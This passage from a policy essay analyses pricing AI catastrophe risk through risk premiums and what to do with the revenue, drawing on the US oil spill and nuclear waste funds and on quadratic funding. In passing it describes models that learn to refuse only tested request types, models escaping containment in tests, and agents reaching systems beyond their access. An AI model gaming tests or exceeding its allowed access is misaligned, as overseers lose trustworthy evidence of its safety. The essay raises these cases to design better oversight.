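The developer makes $28bn more by improving only its score than by taking precautions, and society would be slightly better off if it had done neither. The harm is greater for a less profitable run. If the run earned $40bn, the developer would keep $18bn and society would lose $62bn. A flat charge of $100bn would stop that run, so a discount that developers can earn without becoming safer may be worse than no discount.

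This can happen even if a developer doesn't intend to deceive anyone. If its managers reward staff for improving the rating, the staff will start with the easiest improvements, and some of those will improve test results without making the system safer. Employers similarly lower their premiums without preventing injuries when they persuade injured workers not to file claims.

Penalties could help if the agency had a second way to check whether precautions work. Suppose it sometimes discovered that a developer's precautions were ineffective and charged the full $100bn. Improving only its score would cost the developer $22bn plus the chance of having to pay another $80bn, compared with $50bn for real precautions. The agency would need to catch more than 35% of developers that improve only their scores for real precautions to be cheaper. It could raise the penalty instead, but a developer that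 believed in its precautions would face a ruinous bill if they failed the check.

The fuel-tank insurers avoided most of this problem because they gave discounts for equipment that physically prevents leaks. A double wall works whatever the owner's reason for installing it. Some AI precautions are similar, such as keeping a model on computers with no connection to the internet. But a model trained to refuse dangerous requests may learn to refuse only the kinds that appear in tests. An agency that gave discounts only for physical precautions would be harder to fool, but it would give developers no reason to work on some of the problems that worry people most.

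### How to test this on AI developers

A government could learn more about whether developers take more care by introducing the premium gradually, as Texas did with its bonds. It could randomly choose when each developer's premium would start to depend on how well that developer contained its models. Inspectors would run announced tests that counted towards the premium and unannounced tests that did not. The unannounced tests would have to cover the same dangers by different methods, and inspectors would have to replace them often.

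Suppose models escaped from their test environment in 30 of 100 attempts before pricing began, and in only 5 of 100 announced tests afterwards. If escapes in hidden tests fell to 8, developers had probably improved containment. If they fell only to 28, developers had mostly learned to pass the announced tests. The same comparison would be useful for smaller incidents outside tests, such as AI agents gaining access to systems they weren't supposed to reach. Researchers would have to find those incidents without relying on developers' reports, because a developer could otherwise improve its record by looking less hard.

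With only five frontier developers, one unusual company could determine the result. The agency could get more evidence by comparing different dangers within each company, for example by pricing containment a year before protection against theft. If containment improved while protection against theft stayed the same, the price probably worked. If protection against theft got worse, developers might have moved staff from it to containment. The agency would also need to track how many runs each developer started and whether it moved any to affiliates, since a charge could reduce activity or shift it elsewhere without making developers more careful.

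Data from companies that already buy AI insurance would be easier to collect but harder to interpret. Yin and colleagues describe this problem in Kansas, where banks that joined the state's deposit insurance scheme failed more often than banks that didn't. The insurance might have made bankers reckless, or reckless bankers might have been more eager to join. Similarly, if insured AI companies had fewer accidents, it would be unclear whether the insurance had made them careful or they were careful already.

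## What to do with the money

In the running example, the developer takes the precautions because they reduce its charge from $100bn to $20bn. It would make the same choice whether the government spent the $20bn on hospitals, saved it for disaster victims or left it in a bank account. A Pigouvian tax corrects the payer's decision through the charge itself, so a government can't use the theory behind the tax to decide how to spend the revenue.

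Earmarking, or reserving the revenue for a stated purpose, therefore needs its own justification. Voters might accept a new charge more readily if they know what it pays for, and a reserved fund is harder for later governments to cut. But a charge set at expected loss raises an amount that has no particular connection to what the purpose needs. If safety research could usefully absorb $3bn a year, a $20bn charge would raise far too much. If the charge were so high that every developer closed, it would raise nothing, and the research that might let them reopen safely would lose its funding.

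A government has four main choices. It could save the money for victims, spend it on safety research, add it to general revenue (or share it among citizens), or return it to the industry.

### Why paying victims can backfire

The economists William Baumol and Wallace Oates argue in *The Theory of Environmental Policy* that a government should tax polluters but not pay victims based on the damage they suffer, because such payments weaken the victims' incentive to avoid harm.

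Suppose smoke from a factory spoils $50,000 of a nearby laundry's linen each year, and the laundry could avoid the smoke by moving, which would cost $20,000 a year. Without compensation, the laundry moves. If a fund repays all its losses, it stays, and society loses $50,000 a year instead of $20,000. A fixed payment, made whether or not the laundry moves, would not cause this problem.

The same could happen with smaller AI disasters. A company can protect itself against a cyberattack by keeping offline copies of its records, but it has less reason to do so if a fund will pay for its losses. The fund could discourage this by covering only part of each loss, or by refusing claims from companies that had skipped basic protections.

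Baumol and Oates's objection matters much less when victims can't avoid the harm. Nobody can move away from human extinction, and an ordinary family can do little to prepare for the collapse of a financial system. Compensating these people doesn't make them careless, because they could take no useful precautions anyway.

### How long a compensation fund would take to fill

A compensation fund can help only after a disaster that leaves people alive and a government able to pay them. Even then, it may not have enough money. If one careful developer paid $20bn every year, the fund would take 500 years to collect $10tn, without interest. At a 0.2% annual risk, there would be a 63% chance of a disaster before the fund reached that amount.

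Earning 3% a year above inflation would shorten the fund's wait to reach $10tn to about 94 years, with a 17% chance of a disaster in that time. After ten years, ignoring interest, the fund would hold $200bn, enough to cover the blackout described earlier but only 2% of the larger disaster.

A national government also gains less from saving than a private insurer does. American trust funds generally hold government bonds, so when a fund needs cash, the Treasury has to tax or borrow to redeem them. It would have to do much the same to pay victims without a fund, although collecting the charge in earlier years might have reduced its debt. A fund would mainly help victims by paying them faster and giving them a legal right to payment.

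### The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund

The US government has a fund of this kind for oil spills. Congress created it in 1986 and expanded its role after the Exxon Valdez tanker spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska in 1989. The fund pays for emergency responses and compensates people for certain losses, and the government then tries to recover the money from whoever caused the spill. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025), the fund held $9.6bn at the end of September 2024, up from $485m in 2006.

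The fund has been useful in ordinary emergencies. After an explosion at Smitty's Supply in August 2025, budget officials advanced extra money for the clean-up, as recorded in OpenOMB's *Oil Spill Recovery*. But the fund can spend no more than $1.5bn on any one incident. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill, BP and other companies paid about $67bn in 2018 dollars, nearly 45 times that limit. Victims and the government recovered so much because the companies could afford to pay, and the Congressional Research Service warns that a similar spill involving other companies might turn out differently.

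The fund also partly indemnifies companies that cause spills. The law limits their liability in many cases, and a company that pays more than its limit may ask the fund to reimburse the difference. Oil companies have mostly financed the fund through a tax of a few cents a barrel, which doesn't fall when a company takes better care of its ships or pipelines.

Congress has repeatedly let that tax lapse. It expired at the end of 1994, returned in 2006, and lapsed again throughout 2019. The IRS confirmed that the latest version, at nine cents a barrel, ended on 31 December 2025, and The Tax Adviser still described it as expired in June 2026. Before then, the Congressional Research Service had noted that some might consider an extension unnecessary because the fund was so large. In fiscal 2024, the fund earned $362m in interest, more than it had recently been spending each year.

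That argument works for a tax meant only to fill a fund, but not for a risk charge, because a barrel of oil is just as risky when the fund is full. If an AI premium stopped once a fund had enough money, the developer in the running example would no longer save $80bn by taking precautions. The same argument could be made about the vaccine fund, which holds about 22 years of claims in reserve.

The oil fund can also pay to clean up spills of some untaxed oil, such as crude from oil sands, which the IRS decided in 2011 was not subject to the tax. An AI fund would face a similar mismatch if a small biology model caused a disaster but had used too little compute for its developer to owe the charge. Excluding the victims would be harsh, so the fund would probably have to pay their claims anyway.

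### The Nuclear Waste Fund

Reserving money for a purpose doesn't ensure that a government will achieve it. In 1983 the United States began charging nuclear power companies a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour to pay for permanent disposal of their used fuel. The fee was an advance payment for a service rather than a risk charge. The government planned to bury the fuel under Yucca Mountain in Nevada, but the Obama administration abandoned the project in 2010 after long opposition from the state. In 2013 a federal appeals court ordered the Department of Energy to propose cutting the fee to zero, and the department stopped collecting it the following year.

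The fund has kept growing anyway. The figures below, from the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Fund (NWF) Annual Financial Report Summary*, include small sums from outside the fund.

| In $m | 1983 to September 2025 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Payments from commercial nuclear generators | 21,790 | 8 |
| Interest, gains and other revenue | 37,349 | 1,947 |
| Defence payments and other appropriations | 3,804 | 8 |
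| Total income | 62,942 | 1,963 |
| Total spending | 11,513 | 22 |
| Balance at the end of the period | 51,435 | 51,435 |

Over more than four decades, the programme has spent about 18 cents of every dollar it received. In fiscal 2025, it spent $2m on the first repository. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2025) told Congress that its work on the Yucca Mountain licence in June 2025 consisted of "limited program planning and support activities". For fiscal 2026, the Department of Energy (2025) requested $12m to oversee the fund, including the cost of guarding and maintaining the site.

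The money in the Nuclear Waste Fund has not been lost. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Department of Energy Nuclear Waste Fund's Fiscal Year 2025 Financial Statement Audit* (2025) found that the fund's accounts were fair, although it criticised controls over access to the fund's financial systems. But the government still has nowhere to put the spent fuel. It missed a 1998 deadline to start collecting the fuel and has since paid power companies more than $10bn in damages from general tax revenue.

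The money accumulated partly because of Nevada's opposition, but in 2012 the Blue Ribbon Commission on America's Nuclear Future, a panel appointed by the Obama administration, also blamed federal budget rules. The fees reduced the deficit automatically, but spending them on disposal counted against annual limits and had to compete with other programmes. Congress therefore had a reason to collect the money and leave it unspent.

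An AI safety fund could have trouble getting permission to spend its money and finding good uses for it. If a researcher cost $1m a year, including computing and support, $20bn would pay for 20,000 of them for a year, and there might not be that many qualified people or good projects. The law would need to let the agency spend money without having to win budget approval each year, and say what happens to money the agency can't use well.

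### Matching developers' spending on safety research

Safety research is a strong candidate for the revenue because developers have too little reason to pay for it themselves. If one company discovers a reliable way to keep AI systems contained, its rivals can copy the idea, so each company would rather let another pay for the work.

Trout proposes solving this with quadratic funding, a matching system that Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl set out in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2019). Developers and research institutions would propose projects, and developers would choose which to support. The government would then add money from the premiums. If developers contribute c₁, c₂ and so on, up to cₙ, the project receives

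F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

The formula gives more public money to projects with more supporters. All the projects below attract $4m from developers.

| Contributions | Total the project receives | Public money |
|---|---|---|
| One of $4m | $4m | $0 |
| Two of $2m | $8m | $4m |
| Four of $1m | $16m | $12m |

When four developers have each given $1m, another dollar from one of them raises the project's total by about $4, so that developer will give the dollar if a dollar of research is worth at least 25 cents to it. If another dollar of research is worth exactly 25 cents to each of the four, it is worth $1 to them together, which is what it costs. Each developer therefore stops giving where the group as a whole should stop, even though it considers only its own interests.

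That calculation counts benefits to developers but not to the public, and the premium can align the two. Suppose a discovery would reduce the expected loss from each of four careful developers by 1%. If premiums fell to match, each developer would save $200m, and their combined saving of $800m would equal the reduction in expected harm. Trout notes that only the developers would then have to coordinate, rather than countless potential victims.

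Relying on developers' contributions works less well for research that developers would rather not see. A better test might show that current models are more dangerous than experts had thought, which would raise every premium. The public would benefit from knowing, but no developer would have a financial reason to contribute to it. Trout expects the projects to need little vetting, but the agency would have to keep some of the money for research it chose itself.

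#### Collusion among a few developers

Quadratic funding assumes that contributors are separate and decide independently. Suppose four developers each have a research project that is useful only to that developer. If each puts $4m into its own project, the government adds nothing. But if they agree that each will give $1m to all four projects, every project receives $16m. The developers still spend $16m in total, and the public pays the other $48m for research projects that each benefit only one company.

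A single developer could do the same by splitting its $4m among four affiliates that pretend to be independent. If it used ten affiliates giving $400,000 each, the project would receive $40m. Trout recognises both dangers and says the system would need basic defences.

Those defences would be hard to design with only a handful of developers, who could easily collude in private. The agency could not identify collusion from the contributions alone. If four developers each gave $1m to the same four projects, they might be colluding, or they might all think the projects were valuable. Asking developers not to discuss safety research with each other would prevent some collusion, but also some useful cooperation.

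A single developer could also greatly change how much a project receives. Under quadratic funding, a project would receive $25m if five developers gave $1m each, but only $16m if one of them dropped out. A developer could use that influence to weaken research that would mainly help its rivals. With hundreds of contributors, one withdrawal would make little difference. Trout says quadratic funding needs more testing, and an agency could start with a small part of its research budget and award the rest through ordinary competitive grants.

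### General revenue or a dividend

A government that put the money into general revenue could spend it wherever it would do the most good, or use it to cut taxes that discourage useful activity. For example, if each dollar of income tax costs the economy an extra 30 cents by discouraging work, replacing $20bn of it would save $6bn. That benefit comes from the tax cut, so it doesn't justify charging developers more than the expected loss.

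Faivre and Cen suggest directing revenue from AI taxes to the people who bear AI's costs. A tax on data centres, for instance, could help residents whose electricity bills have risen. Everyone bears the risk of catastrophe, so the closest equivalent would be an equal dividend. Dividing $20bn a year among 340 million Americans would give each about $59.

A dividend is also the only way to compensate people for the risk of extinction, because they have to receive the money while they are alive. It avoids the problem Baumol and Oates identified, since nobody gets more by being less careful. But the people at risk include the rest of the world, and the same sum divided among 8 billion people would be only $2.50 each.

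Faivre and Cen also describe Sam Altman's proposed American Equity Fund, which would share the gains from owning AI companies with citizens. The payments would depend on how well the companies did, not on how much danger they created, so citizens would receive more from a profitable, reckless developer than from a careful one that earned less.

### Returning money to developers

Returning the money to the industry could make a large charge easier for developers to accept, but the refund must not be proportional to what each developer paid. If the government returned 70% of every payment, the careless developer would pay a net $30bn and the careful one $6bn. Precautions that cost $30bn would then save the developer only $24bn, so it would not take them. In this example, any refund above 62.5% would have the same result.

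Calling the refund a research grant wouldn't change this. If a developer already planned to spend $14bn on safety research, a $14bn grant would free that money for something else. The grant would reward care only if it depended on how useful the research was. The public would gain more if the developer had to publish the results.

Sweden avoided most of this problem by dividing its refund among many power plants according to how much energy they produced. The method works less well with few developers, because each gets back a noticeable part of its own payment. If five developers shared the money equally, a developer that cut its charge by $80bn would reduce its refund by $16bn. The remaining $64bn saving would still justify the precautions, but an agency with less room for error might have to raise the charge to make up the difference.

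Refunds also weaken the charge's effect on how many runs developers carry out. Suppose a run earns $40bn, and a careful developer spends $30bn on precautions and pays a $20bn charge. If the charge is fully refunded, the developer keeps $10bn and goes ahead, although the run costs society $10bn more than it is worth.

Raising research budgets to offset the charge on virus research would involve a similar trade-off. But scientists would still have to compete for the money, so a laboratory with a dangerous project would not automatically get its payment back. Farquhar and colleagues argue that the arrangement replaces a large, unpredictable cost to disaster agencies with a smaller, predictable cost to the funders who choose the research. The case for compensating AI companies is weaker, since they sell their products for profit and the charge is partly meant to stop training runs that aren't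 worth their risk.

### When the state relies on the charge

Five careful developers paying $20bn each would bring in $100bn a year. If the government used that money for pensions or tax cuts, it would lose funding for them whenever a developer stopped a dangerous run or made it safer.

Suppose a developer found a new precaution that cost $5bn and reduced its expected loss from $20bn to $10bn. Society would gain $5bn, but the government would lose $10bn in revenue if it lowered the premium to match. A finance ministry might therefore press the agency to doubt that the precaution works. Without a lower premium, the developer would have little reason to adopt it.

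Short terms in office strengthen the temptation to spend the money. If a single developer paid $20bn a year and the annual chance of disaster were 0.2%, a government in power for four years would collect $80bn and have a 99.2% chance of leaving office without a disaster. If it spent the money on popular programmes, its successors would inherit the spending commitments while still facing the risk.

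Earmarking the revenue only shifts this dependence to the people who receive the money. Safety researchers paid from the charge would have a stake in dangerous runs continuing, and so would citizens who had come to expect a dividend. A full refund to the industry would leave the government with no revenue to protect, but it would let more dangerous runs go ahead.

A better safeguard would be to separate the people who set the premium from those who spend the revenue. The agency that sets the premium could have a budget fixed in advance, so that it had no financial reason to set the premium too high or too low. The government could use most of the revenue for costs that don't recur, such as paying down debt or building stockpiles of medical equipment. Then no pension or research salary would depend on the revenue lost when a developer became safer or abandoned a training run.
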